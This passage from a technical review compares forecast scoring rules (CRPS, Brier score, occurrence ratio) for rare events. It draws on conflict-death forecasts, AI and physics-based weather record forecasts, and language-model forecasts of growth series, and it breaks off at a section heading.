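Conflict forecasting has the features the example relies on, because most places have no deaths and a few have enormous numbers. Researchers at PRIO and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts deaths in armed conflict. For its 2023/24 challenge, thirteen teams predicted distributions of monthly deaths in fighting that involves a state. Some forecast for countries worldwide, and others for cells of a grid covering Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 km across at the equator. The forecasts covered every year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October, and the period from July 2024 to June 2025, which was still in the future when the teams submitted. According to Hegre and colleagues, 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months in the data had no deaths.

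The main metric was the CRPS. The organizers computed it on the number of deaths rather than its logarithm, which the previous competition had used, because they thought this would usefully reward models that predicted more than zero deaths. The two secondary metrics were the interval score for a 90% interval and a binned version of the logarithmic (ignorance) score. The organizers didn't include the Brier score.

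For the binned score, the organizers sort each forecast's 1,000 draws into 11 bins, from exactly zero to more than 1,000 deaths. They add one artificial draw to every bin so that no outcome has a probability of zero, then take the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of draws in the bin where the outcome fell. The score therefore lies between 0.014 and about 10, however many people die. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the article, notes that binning makes the score improper, but the published version says that, without the artificial draws, the score is proper for the probabilities of the bins.

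Applied to the 1,000-case example, the challenge's metrics disagree.

| Metric (lower is better) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Interval score, 90% interval | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| Binned ignorance score | 0.014 | 0.165 |
| Brier score, at least 25 deaths | 0 | 0.0099 |

Both secondary metrics give the same ranking as the Brier score. B gains nothing on the binned score because forecasts of 300 and 350 fall in the same bin as the 400 deaths that occurred. The interval score penalizes B because its 10% chance of 30 deaths stretches every quiet interval from 0 to 30. This penalty disappears if the chance is small enough. With a 4% chance, the 90% interval would shrink to zero, and B would win on the interval score by 10 to 20 while still forecasting about five times as many exceedances as occurred.

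A few large numbers can greatly change the CRPS, as one of the challenge's benchmarks shows. It forecast that deaths would continue at the last known month's level, with some random variation. At the country level in 2023, its CRPS was 679, compared with 53.5 for a forecast of no deaths anywhere. The thresholds that the observed deaths reached can add no more than the number of deaths, which averaged 53.5, so at least 625 of the 679 came from higher thresholds, because the benchmark had forecast far too many deaths. The 2023 score accounted for 72% of the benchmark's six-year average of 158. Over the other five years, its CRPS averaged 54.0, better than the all-zero forecast's 57.5. Its binned ignorance score, however, was 1.12 in both 2022 and 2023.

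The CRPS reveals overprediction when the excess extends over thousands of deaths, because m in the formula p²m is then large and the penalty is obvious. It is more likely to hide overprediction when forecasts give a modest probability to a modest number of deaths in many places.

Hegre and colleagues planned to publish a full evaluation in autumn 2025. In February 2025, partway through the forecast period, PRIO reported that a benchmark called Conflictology was ahead of every team for both countries and grid cells. Conflictology treats the numbers of deaths in the previous 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes. Tree-based models from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich came closest to it at the grid level. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, by the models' developers (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026), reports that VIEWS ranked them first among the contributions at that level for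 the true-future forecasts. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so this ranking doesn't show whether the models also overtook it. None of these rankings shows which systems forecast too many exceedances.

### One cell can outweigh thousands

The models by Mittermaier and colleagues first estimate the probability that anyone will die in a cell in a given month, and then the distribution of deaths if anyone does. If the probability of any deaths is 3%, 30 of the 1,000 draws come from that distribution and the other 970 are zero. In the average month of the training data, under 0.4% of cells had any deaths. In the test years the share was about 1% (1,277 to 1,683 of 157,320 cell-months a year).

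The table compares their main model with a forecast of no deaths anywhere.

| Year | CRPS, all-zero forecast | CRPS, main model | Difference | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1444 | 0.1300 | 0.0144 | 10.0% |
| 2019 | 0.1154 | 0.1010 | 0.0144 | 12.5% |
| 2020 | 0.1319 | 0.1180 | 0.0139 | 10.5% |
| 2021 | 0.9398 | 0.9246 | 0.0152 | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 1.1375 | 1.1274 | 0.0101 | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 0.2236 | 0.2147 | 0.0089 | 4.0% |

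The model's CRPS rose almost ninefold between 2018 and 2022, although its advantage over the all-zero forecast changed much less. Across the six years, the model's CRPS had a correlation of 0.99998 with total deaths. The all-zero forecast's correlation is exactly 1 because its CRPS is the average number of deaths. The model's binned ignorance score had a correlation of only 0.64 with total deaths, but 0.98 with the number of cell-months in which anyone died.

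The published errors also show how concentrated the deaths were. For an all-zero forecast, the mean squared error is the average of the squared deaths, which was 81,845 in 2021. Dividing this by the average number of deaths, 0.9398, gives about 87,000. The result is an average of deaths per cell-month, weighted by deaths, so it cannot exceed the largest value. At least one cell therefore had 87,000 or more recorded deaths in a single month, at least 59% of the deaths in the whole grid that year. A forecast 3% closer in that one cell-month would have improved the CRPS by more than the model improved on the all-zero forecast across the entire grid.

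This shows that a few outcomes can determine the level of the CRPS, but not that they determined the ranking, because an error that every system makes cancels out in a comparison. The ranking becomes fragile only when systems differ in those few cells. No system in the table came close to forecasting the catastrophe of 2021, and the main model stayed ahead of the all-zero forecast in all six years.

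The CRPS penalizes overprediction in peaceful cells only lightly. Suppose a model gave every peaceful cell-month a 1% chance of 30 deaths. This would add only about 0.003 to its CRPS, less than the main model's advantage over the all-zero forecast in any year. Each year, it would also add about 1,560 forecast exceedances of 25 deaths, nearly as many as the cell-months with any deaths. The Brier score at 25 deaths would rise by just 0.0001, so an evaluator would need the occurrence ratio to notice the overprediction. Mittermaier and colleagues build in a small chance of violence everywhere, and none of their samples contains only zeros, but they did not check whether these chances add up to too many events.

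They were concerned that such small differences between models might be meaningless, so they ran a simulation. They generated a year of outcomes with a realistic share of zeros, drawing the non-zero values from a distribution fitted to observed values below 1,000 deaths. They then created nearly perfect forecasts and made them worse in two ways. In the first, they swapped some forecasts for violent cells with all-zero forecasts from other cells. In the second, they randomly shifted the forecast number of deaths up or down.

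In the simulation for 2018, the CRPS rose from 0.007 with perfect placement to 0.172 when only 10% of the forecasts for violent cells were in the right place. Each additional 10% of misplaced forecasts raised the CRPS by about 0.018 for 2018 and 0.027 for 2023. The paper's best models beat the best benchmark by 0.007 on average, equivalent to placing roughly 3 to 4% more of the violent cells correctly, and the paper concludes that the improvement is real rather than random variation. The simulation supports the claim that a difference of this size could matter, but it doesn't measure how much the difference would vary by chance. It also doesn't test for overprediction of occurrence, because swapping forecasts keeps the number of violent forecasts the same. A simulation that added false alarms without removing correct forecasts would test that directly.

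Mittermaier and colleagues also ranked six forecasts, their main model and five benchmarks, within each country. Averaged over all countries and years, the model came fifth on the CRPS. About half the countries had no deaths in a given year. In those countries, if the model gave any probability to deaths, it ranked behind benchmarks that forecast only zeros, however small the difference in score. The model had the best average rank when they kept only the countries and years with deaths. They argue that performance matters most in these cases, but selecting cases by their outcome creates the forecaster's dilemma. The CRPS over all cells is better evidence for their model than either ranking.

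### Counting cells above a threshold

*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) gives an example of overprediction at a threshold, from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. Seven grid cells each had more than seven deaths. The VIEWS model predicted 19 such cells, and ShapeFinder, a model that looks for similar patterns in past conflicts, predicted eight. Schincariol compares the VIEWS forecast to a blurred image, in which high values from the previous year spread into the surrounding cells.

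Blurring of this kind could produce the pattern in the 1,000-case example, where the forecast expects a little violence in many places that stay quiet. But these are point forecasts, so counting the cells forecast above seven deaths does not give an occurrence ratio. Suppose each of the 19 cells had a 37% chance of 20 deaths and otherwise had none. The mean would be 7.4 deaths per cell, so a correct forecast of the mean would put all 19 cells above seven deaths, although only about seven cells would be expected to exceed that threshold. The count therefore cannot show whether the exceedance probabilities behind the VIEWS forecast were too high. Schincariol also chose the example to introduce a competing model, and one border region over six months is little evidence about the VIEWS model in general.

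### Better amounts with worse probabilities

The clearest evidence from conflict forecasting comes from HydraNet, a neural network that forecasts both the probability and magnitude of violence in a grid cell. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) compares it with an earlier VIEWS system and a baseline that assumes no change from the past, using the 36 months from 2016 to 2018 and excluding the Middle East. The table shows the results for violence involving a state.

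| Measure | No-change baseline | VIEWS | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of log deaths (lower is better) | 0.01 | not available | 0.004 |
| Average precision (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Brier score for any deaths (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

HydraNet had less than half the baseline's error on the amounts. It also had the best average precision, which measures how well a system ranks the violent cells above the others. Yet its Brier score was the worst of the three. For violence against civilians, HydraNet again had a lower squared error than the baseline (0.003 against 0.01) but a worse Brier score (0.007 against 0.006).

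Von der Maase attributes the baseline's competitive Brier scores to its conservative forecasting. But violence occurred in about 0.5% of cases, so a forecast of zero probability in every case would have scored about 0.005, better than both HydraNet and the baseline. The baseline was therefore conservative only compared with HydraNet.

A Brier score above the base rate is also a sign that at least some forecasts were too high. The expected score for a case is (p − π)² + π(1 − π). If a forecaster never overpredicts, p lies between 0 and π, so the first term is at most π² and the sum is at most π. Averaged over all cases, the expected score therefore cannot exceed the base rate. HydraNet's score of 0.009 is nearly twice the base rate, so it must have overpredicted violence in some cells, unless violence involving a state was almost twice as common in the test as the quoted 0.5%. A score below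 the base rate does not rule out overprediction. System B in the 1,000-case example scored 0.0099, just below its base rate of 0.01.

The training method may explain the overprediction, though the study did not test this. Von der Maase chose loss functions that emphasize rare events, trained the network mostly on violent regions at first, and tuned it for average precision. Average precision depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so it does not penalize probabilities that are too high everywhere. It would take a reliability diagram or an occurrence ratio to show how widespread the overprediction was.

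Despite these results, reporting the true probability π still gives a better expected Brier score than always reporting zero, by the average of π². When the event is rare and hard to predict, this advantage is tiny. If every cell had a probability of 0.005, the advantage would be 0.000025, and even a slight tendency to overpredict could cancel it. A forecast of zero everywhere is hard to beat on the Brier score for the same reason as on the CRPS at the grid level.

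A system can forecast amounts better than a rival but exceedance probabilities worse, as HydraNet did. However, the continuous score was the squared error of a point forecast, and von der Maase left the CRPS for a later version. This difference between the scores also depended on the region. With the Middle East included, HydraNet was worse than the baseline on both scores for violence involving a state, with a squared error of 0.024 against 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.01.

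None of these studies gives both the CRPS and the Brier score for the same conflict forecasts, so it is plausible but not demonstrated that a system has won such a comparison on the CRPS while forecasting too many exceedances. The organizers of the VIEWS challenge have published every submitted forecast as a set of draws, so anyone can check this by counting the draws with at least 25 deaths and computing the Brier score and the occurrence ratio for each team.

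## Evidence from forecasts of temperature and wind records

Weather researchers have reported the CRPS, the Brier score and the occurrence ratio Q for the same forecasts, a comparison that is missing for conflict forecasts. Wang and colleagues scored forecasts of daily maximum temperature for one to seven days ahead, issued on 292 days between 15 March and 31 December 2022. The forecasts covered 6,693 land cells of a global grid, giving 13.7 million cases. The event was a temperature above the highest value for that cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. It occurred 42,007 times, or in 0.31% of cases. The observed temperatures came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from measurements and a weather model.

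They tested the ECMWF ensemble and two AI systems: WeatherNext 2, which produces an ensemble, and Pangu-Weather, which produces a single forecast. They scored each system's forecasts before and after a standard statistical correction.

### The Gaussian correction

Weather ensembles are often too narrow near the ground. Wessel and colleagues found that the spread of the ECMWF ensemble was only 65–70% of its typical error at short lead times. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) deals with this by replacing the ensemble with a normal, or Gaussian, distribution:

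mean = a + b·x̄, variance = c² + e²·s²

Here x̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the ensemble. The coefficients a and b correct forecasts that are consistently too warm or too cold, and c and e adjust the spread. Wang and colleagues chose the values that gave the lowest average CRPS over 60 recent forecasts for the cell and its neighbours, and repeated the fit for every new forecast. For Pangu-Weather, they estimated the spread from the differences between successive forecasts for the same day.

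Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the fit gives a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 1.5 and e = 1. The corrected distribution has a mean of 33.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1.8 °C. If the original distribution was also normal, the chance of passing 37 °C rises from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 38. Days near 37 °C hardly affect the fit, so the new figure may not be accurate.

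### Better temperature forecasts with worse record probabilities

The table gives the results. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only temperatures above the record. A kelvin (K) is the same size as a degree Celsius.

| Forecast | CRPS (K) | Threshold-weighted CRPS (10⁻³ K) | Brier score (10⁻⁴) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 1.023 | 2.00 | 28.19 | 1.09 |
| ECMWF ensemble, rolling EMOS | 0.815 | 2.14 | 30.01 | 2.81 |
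| Pangu-Weather, raw | 1.163 | 2.29 | 29.73 | 0.67 |
| Pangu-Weather, fixed EMOS | 0.793 | 1.72 | 24.27 | 1.85 |
| Pangu-Weather, rolling EMOS | 0.796 | 2.34 | 29.66 | 2.93 |
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 0.964 | 1.77 | 25.01 | 0.37 |
| WeatherNext 2, rolling EMOS | 0.687 | 1.60 | 23.76 | 1.97 |
| Pangu-Weather, tail-aware correction | 0.746 | 1.52 | 21.21 | 1.07 |

The correction improved the CRPS of the ECMWF ensemble by 20% but made its Brier score for records 6% worse. The raw ensemble forecast about the right number of records, and the corrected one forecast nearly three times too many. Always forecasting the base rate of 0.31% would have given a Brier score of about 31, ignoring the area weights that Wang and colleagues used, so the corrected ensemble was hardly better.

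The threshold-weighted CRPS also got worse, by 7%. This was not visible in the full CRPS because the correction improved the score by 0.208 K below the record, about 1,500 times the 0.00014 K it lost above the record.

The corrected ensemble was nevertheless better at ranking the cases. Wang and colleagues measured discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen record received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one, which rose from 0.980 to 0.989. The correction therefore improved the temperature forecast and the ranking of risky days but made the probabilities less accurate. Wang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the change in the Brier score, but the 95% intervals for Q are far apart, at 0.92–1.32 before the correction and 2.40–3.29 after it.

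Two sets of forecasts can have nearly the same CRPS but differ greatly in how well they predict records, as the two EMOS versions for Pangu-Weather show. The fixed version used coefficients fitted once for each cell, using forecasts from 2018–2020. Its CRPS was 0.793 K and the rolling version's was 0.796 K, a difference of 0.4%. But the rolling version's Brier score was 22% worse and its threshold-weighted CRPS 36% worse. The versions differ in their training period, their measure of spread and their treatment of the seasons, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

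Forecasts can also improve in CRPS without clearly improving at high thresholds. *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (2025) combines ECMWF ensembles of different resolutions. Adding high-resolution members improved the CRPS of the corrected wind forecasts, but at thresholds of 10 and 15 m/s, none of the combinations had a significantly better Brier score than corrected low-resolution forecasts alone.

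### When the Brier score improves too

For WeatherNext 2, the rolling correction improved every score in the table, lowering the CRPS by 29%, the threshold-weighted CRPS by 10% and the Brier score by 5%. But Q rose from 0.37 to 1.97, meaning that the raw system forecast just over a third as many records as occurred and the corrected system forecast about twice as many.

The corrected forecasts rightly received a better Brier score, because they were closer to the outcomes on average. But an evaluator could not have told from the scores alone that they now overpredicted records. Besides Q, the split of the Brier score by outcome strongly suggested this. Cases without a record contributed 11.5 of the 23.8 units, almost half. For the tail-aware correction, whose Q was close to 1, they contributed 5.1 of 21.2, or about a quarter. The observed frequencies confirm the overprediction. When corrected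 WeatherNext 2 gave a record a probability of 6–10%, the average forecast was 8.0%, but records occurred only 2.4% of the time.

Wessel and colleagues found the same pattern in the ECMWF ensemble. They used a finer grid and a different reference data set, and their record was specific to the hour of the day. Three days ahead, a Gaussian correction improved the CRPS by 14%, the Brier score for records by 14% and the threshold-weighted CRPS by 11–12%. The correction raised Q from about 0.68 to the 1.4 already mentioned. (They publish the inverse ratio, observed records divided by forecast ones.)

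The same kind of correction, applied to the same ensemble in the same year, worsened the Brier score in one study and improved it in the other. One likely reason is that the uncorrected probabilities differed. Adding probability above the record helps when the ensemble gives records too little probability, as in Wessel and colleagues' test, but can hurt when the total probability it gives them is already about right. The studies also used different grids, training data and definitions of daily temperature, and neither tested which difference was responsible.

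### Higher thresholds, fewer events

Wang and colleagues repeated the test at a lower threshold, the 99th percentile of each month's temperatures. They also repeated it at two higher thresholds, adding half or all of the local standard deviation of daily temperature to the record. The table shows Q at each threshold.

| Threshold | Events | ECMWF, rolling EMOS | WeatherNext 2, rolling EMOS | Pangu-Weather, fixed EMOS | Pangu-Weather, tail-aware |
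|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 307,394 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Record | 42,007 | 2.81 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 1.07 |
| Record + 0.5 SD | 6,106 | 5.30 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 1.02 |
| Record + 1 SD | 654 | 12.48 | 6.71 | 3.47 | 0.91 |

All three Gaussian corrections overpredicted exceedances more as the threshold rose. At the highest threshold, the corrected ECMWF ensemble predicted about 8,000 exceedances, but 654 occurred.

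The absolute differences in the Brier score shrank as the threshold became more extreme. The tail-aware correction beat corrected WeatherNext 2 by 2.52 units at the record, 0.84 at half a standard deviation beyond it and 0.18 at the highest threshold. As a share of the score of a constant base-rate forecast, however, the gap grew from about 8% to 19% and then 38% across the same three thresholds.

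The figures for the highest threshold are uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 7.0 to 29.6 for the corrected ECMWF ensemble and from 0.59 to 1.77 for the tail-aware method, which could therefore be substantially wrong in either direction. The 654 events may represent as few as 94 combinations of cell and day, because forecasts issued on seven different dates can cover the same day in the same cell. One heatwave can also cover many cells. Wang and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the intervals by resampling whole weeks of forecasts, with all their cells and lead times.

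Resampling data from 2022 cannot show how much the results would differ in another year, so Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on 2020. They left out WeatherNext 2 because its archive covered only 2022. The fixed Pangu-Weather correction had a Q of 1.83, almost the same as in 2022, and the corrected ECMWF ensemble had a Q of 4.89. Overprediction therefore occurred in both years, although its size varied.

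### Repairing the record probabilities

Wang and colleagues developed the tail-aware method themselves. It is a neural network that turns Pangu-Weather's forecasts into an ensemble. They trained it with a combination of the ordinary CRPS and a version that emphasises the upper tail. The trained network is not public, so other researchers cannot rerun it.

Compared with corrected WeatherNext 2, the method had an 11% better Brier score for records but a 9% worse CRPS. It generally gave records less probability, which lowered its Brier loss by 6.42 units in cases without a record and raised it by 3.90 in cases with one, for a net improvement of 2.52. At the 99th percentile, the two differences almost cancelled, at −21.44 and +21.10, and the interval for the net difference included zero. A user who worries mainly about missed records might still prefer WeatherNext 2.

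Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler repair, isotonic recalibration, which worked about as well as the tail-aware method. They applied it to corrected WeatherNext 2, replacing each record probability with the frequency observed after similar forecasts among the previous 60. Q fell from 1.97 to 0.97 and the Brier score from 23.8 to 21.0. The tail-aware method had a Brier score of 21.2, and the interval for the difference included zero. The recalibration used only past forecasts, so this is a fair test of what a forecaster could have achieved, assuming the ERA5 data had arrived in time. It adjusts only the probability at the record threshold and leaves the rest of the temperature distribution unchanged.

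If corrected WeatherNext 2's excess probability had been spread evenly over all cases, it would have added only about 0.09 units to the Brier score. Recalibration removed 2.7 units, about 30 times as much, so most of the avoidable loss came from particular cases in which the forecast probability was badly wrong.

At eight to ten days, the tail-aware method had a Q of 1.09, much nearer 1 than the 2.73 for corrected WeatherNext 2, but its discrimination was clearly worse, at 0.889 against 0.965. On day 10, the published figures imply Brier scores of about 30.0 for the tail-aware method and 32.5 for WeatherNext 2. Recalibrating both on the same cases would have reversed the order, with 29.5 for the tail-aware method and 28.0 for WeatherNext 2. The average Q also obscured regional errors. On day 7, the tail-aware method's Q was 1.71 in the fifth of cells where records lie closest to ordinary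 hot days.

Q sometimes showed a change too small for the Brier score to detect. When Wang and colleagues trained the network without emphasizing the tail, its Q at eight to ten days rose from 1.09 to 1.34, well beyond what chance would explain, while the interval for the change in the Brier score included zero.

### Untested causes

Wang and colleagues measured the net effect of the Gaussian corrections but did not separate its causes. A corrected distribution can give a record too much probability because its mean is too high, because it is too wide, or because temperatures have a shorter upper tail than a normal distribution. Any of the three can make Q grow with the threshold, so that growth cannot be used to distinguish them. The table uses the running example.

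| Error in the forecast | Q at 37 °C | Q at 37.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean too high by 0.5 °C | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation of 2.3 °C instead of 2 °C | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Normal shape, correct mean and standard deviation, but true distribution triangular | 1.4 | 3.7 |

Wessel and colleagues suggest that a normal distribution leads to overprediction because its tail is too heavy for record temperatures. But when Wang and colleagues required their network to produce normal distributions, its Q was 1.06, compared with 1.01 for the ordinary version. This is weak evidence that a normal distribution does not always lead to large overprediction, because each figure comes from a single training run and the network differs from EMOS in many other ways.

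The excess does not come from tiny probabilities on ordinary days. Wang and colleagues represented each Gaussian distribution by 50 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest being the 99th percentile. If the existing record lay above that quantile, the forecast probability of a new record counted as zero, so only forecasts that gave a record at least a 1% chance could add to Q.

Wessel and colleagues got too many records even though they fitted their correction by least squares, so fitting by the CRPS is not necessary for the problem either. According to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, minimising the CRPS tends to give narrower distributions than maximum likelihood, the other common method, which would usually mean less probability beyond a record. In the same paper, simple normal-type corrections, neural networks and generative models all gave unreliable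 forecasts of extreme wind speeds in Britain, so more flexible models did not solve the problem. Adding a penalty for errors in the tail helped, but worsened calibration for ordinary winds.

Dropping the assumption of a fixed shape can cause the opposite error. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) turned single forecasts into distributions with a method that uses only past observed values. If those values also define the record, every new forecast assigns zero probability to breaking it. Q is then zero, and the threshold-weighted CRPS equals the amount by which the temperature exceeded the record, whichever weather model produced the forecast.

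They avoided this in their main comparison by fitting the distributions to the same 2020 data that they scored. By that measure, the AI model GraphCast was better than ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast for every variable and type of record. The method removes miscalibration before scoring, so it measures how much information a forecast contains and cannot detect overprediction.

### Far beyond the record

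*Beyond the record* compares uncorrected ensembles from four AI systems (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini) with the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble on 2022 land temperatures and winds. The records come from 1979–2021, and the higher thresholds lie beyond them by up to two standard deviations of the local monthly extreme across years.

The Q of 8.31 given earlier for the ECMWF ensemble was for two-day forecasts of heat two standard deviations beyond the record. U-Cast and GenCast-mini also forecast too many such cases, with Q at 2.22 and 2.52, while ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 forecast too few, at 0.64 and 0.68. All four AI systems still had better Brier scores and threshold-weighted CRPS than the ECMWF ensemble. A system can therefore score much better than a poor reference forecast and still predict too many or too few exceedances.

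For wind at this depth, WeatherNext 2 did worse than the ECMWF ensemble. Ten days ahead, its threshold-weighted CRPS was 4.8% worse, its Brier score was 20.8% worse, and its Q was 5.32. U-Cast's threshold-weighted CRPS was 4.6% worse than the ensemble's, but its Brier score was 2.6% better. The two systems had nearly the same weighted score, although U-Cast's probabilities of passing the threshold were much more accurate. Errors in how far the wind goes past the threshold can offset better probabilities at the threshold itself.

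The ordinary CRPS could also mislead in the other direction, by giving a worse score to a system that forecast record winds better. Two days ahead, the CRPS for wind forecasts was 19.5% worse for ArchesWeatherGen and 18.6% worse for U-Cast than for the ECMWF ensemble. With the record as the threshold, however, both systems had better Brier scores than the ensemble, and their threshold-weighted CRPS was better by 18.9% and 16.1%, respectively.

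About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in the threshold-weighted CRPS for heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record was set. For cold two standard deviations beyond the record, the improvement came from cases in which that cold occurred, where WeatherNext 2's average loss was 0.379 K, compared with 0.737 K for the ECMWF ensemble.

Only 28 of about 4.8 million cases passed the highest heat threshold, and 200 passed the highest wind threshold. Each case is one cell at one 12-hour interval, so a few heatwaves or storms may account for many of them. The study describes its comparisons as specific to this sample and gives no confidence intervals. A Q of 8.31 means that the ensemble predicted roughly 230 exceedances of the heat threshold, compared with the 28 observed. That excess is hard to attribute to chance if the events were independent, but a few large errors in the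 same heatwave could produce much of it.

### The choice of reference data

Whether a value counts as a record depends on the data used to check the forecasts. ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 km and comes from one fixed version of ECMWF's model. The main alternative, HRES-fc0, is the starting state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. It has a resolution of about 9 km and comes from a newer version of the model. Both are estimates of the weather. Using the same thresholds, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both.

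Changing the reference in *Beyond the record* can have a large effect on Q because it changes the number of observed events while the forecasts and thresholds stay the same. For wind two standard deviations beyond the record, the number of observed events rises from 200 to 552. Ignoring area weights, this would lower WeatherNext 2's Q at ten days from 5.3 to about 1.9. Most of the model's apparent overprediction of extreme wind therefore depends on using ERA5 as the reference, which is plausible because the model's developers fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0. For extreme heat, the number of observed events falls from 28 to 21, which would raise the ECMWF ensemble's Q from 8.3 to about 11. The ensemble would therefore still overpredict extreme heat, although the thresholds still come from ERA5 and may not suit the ensemble's own climate.

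The choice of reference data can also change rankings. In Wessel and colleagues' test, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen were the two AI systems that forecast record heat better than the ECMWF ensemble when HRES-fc0 was the reference. With ERA5 as the reference, the ensemble was ahead at a lead time of three days but behind at three and a half. Most of the AI systems' losses under ERA5 came from records that existed only in HRES-fc0. The systems had forecast these with high probability, which counted as correct with HRES-fc0 and as a false alarm with ERA5.

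The choice of reference also affects an earlier dispute. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, reported that ECMWF's high-resolution forecast was better than AI models on records that had occurred. That comparison is open to the forecaster's dilemma. *Beyond the record* revisits the question with forecasts for 2020. On the same ERA5 heat records, the typical error of the ECMWF forecast two days ahead was 2.27 K when measured against ERA5 and 0.87 K against HRES-fc0. GraphCast's typical errors were 1.42 K and 1.40 K, respectively. GraphCast therefore had the smaller error against ERA5 and ECMWF had the smaller error against HRES-fc0, although the forecasts and selected events were the same.

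To get around this problem, Wessel and colleagues adjusted the Brier score for the estimated rate at which the two data sets disagree. The AI systems then scored better whichever data set was treated as the truth. They also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the ECMWF ensemble's at a lead time of three days and 19% better at three and a half days. But 50–52% of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 9–21% of the records in HRES-fc0. A forecast that is well calibrated for the average over a grid cell may still give far too low a probability of a record at a particular station.

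## What a single threshold misses, and how to choose thresholds

A Brier score at one threshold does not depend on how far beyond that threshold a forecast puts its probability. Suppose two forecasters each give a probability of 0.8 to a maximum temperature of exactly 30 °C. One puts the remaining 0.2 on 36 °C and the other puts it on 45 °C. Both give a probability of 0.2 of exceeding 35 °C, so their Brier scores at 35 °C are equal whatever the outcome, but their CRPS values differ.

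| Observed temperature | Brier score at 35 °C (both) | CRPS, forecast with 36 °C | CRPS, forecast with 45 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 0.04 | 0.24 °C | 0.60 °C |
| 36 °C | 0.64 | 3.84 °C | 4.20 °C |
| 45 °C | 0.64 | 12.84 °C | 9.60 °C |

If the temperature is 30 °C, each forecast's exceedance probability is off by 0.2 at every threshold between 30 °C and that forecast's higher value. That range is 6 °C wide for one forecast and 15 °C wide for the other, so integrating the squared error over all thresholds gives 0.2² × 6 = 0.24 °C and 0.2² × 15 = 0.60 °C. A second threshold would distinguish the forecasts only if it lay between 36 and 45 °C. At 40 °C, for example, they give probabilities of 0 and 0.2, but both give 0.2 at 32 °C and 0 at 50 °C.

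### Language models forecasting growth

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that this blind spot can reverse a comparison between forecasters. They had language models forecast series that were growing but might stop, and compared each model's accuracy with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv for its main test. Freeciv is an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities and fight wars. The evaluators stop each game at turn 60 and give the model a written report of the game so far. The model then forecasts amounts such as a civilization's treasury or number of cities, 30 to 210 turns later. For each amount it gives five quantiles, which are the values it expects the outcome to fall below with probabilities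 of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. The nine models in the main comparison made almost no mistakes about the current turn, so misreading the report does not explain the forecast errors.

Merrill and colleagues joined the quantiles with straight lines to get a cumulative distribution and calculated the CRPS from it. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is positive if more capable models forecast better. Outside the game, the models saw only unlabelled numbers.

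| Series | How far ahead | Correlation of capability with accuracy on the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Freeciv | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 |

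With the Brier score, by contrast, the correlation was +0.45 on yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, such as whether a treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. For measles, the Brier score correlation stayed flat as the horizon lengthened, while the CRPS correlation changed sign.

The yes-or-no questions might have been different in kind, so Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores from the five-quantile forecasts. They used the four game quantities that often fell (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and set each threshold at the median outcome across 55 simulated worlds. Across all horizons, the correlation was +0.50 for these Brier scores and −0.51 for the CRPS of the same forecasts.

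For measles, raising the threshold did not reveal the error. Merrill and colleagues tried thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. For forecasts sixteen weeks ahead, the correlation was +0.28 at the 10th percentile, +0.55 at the 60th and +0.43 at the 90th. They recommend Brier scores at a range of high thresholds as an alternative to the CRPS, but by their figures those thresholds would have to be above the 90th percentile to reveal the error.

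Some thresholds would have to be much higher. Five models had a mean CRPS above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, whereas three of the best had about 400 at 16 weeks. A Brier score never exceeds 1, so a CRPS of 100,000 cases requires errors at thresholds spanning at least 100,000 cases.

### Upper quantiles that followed the growth

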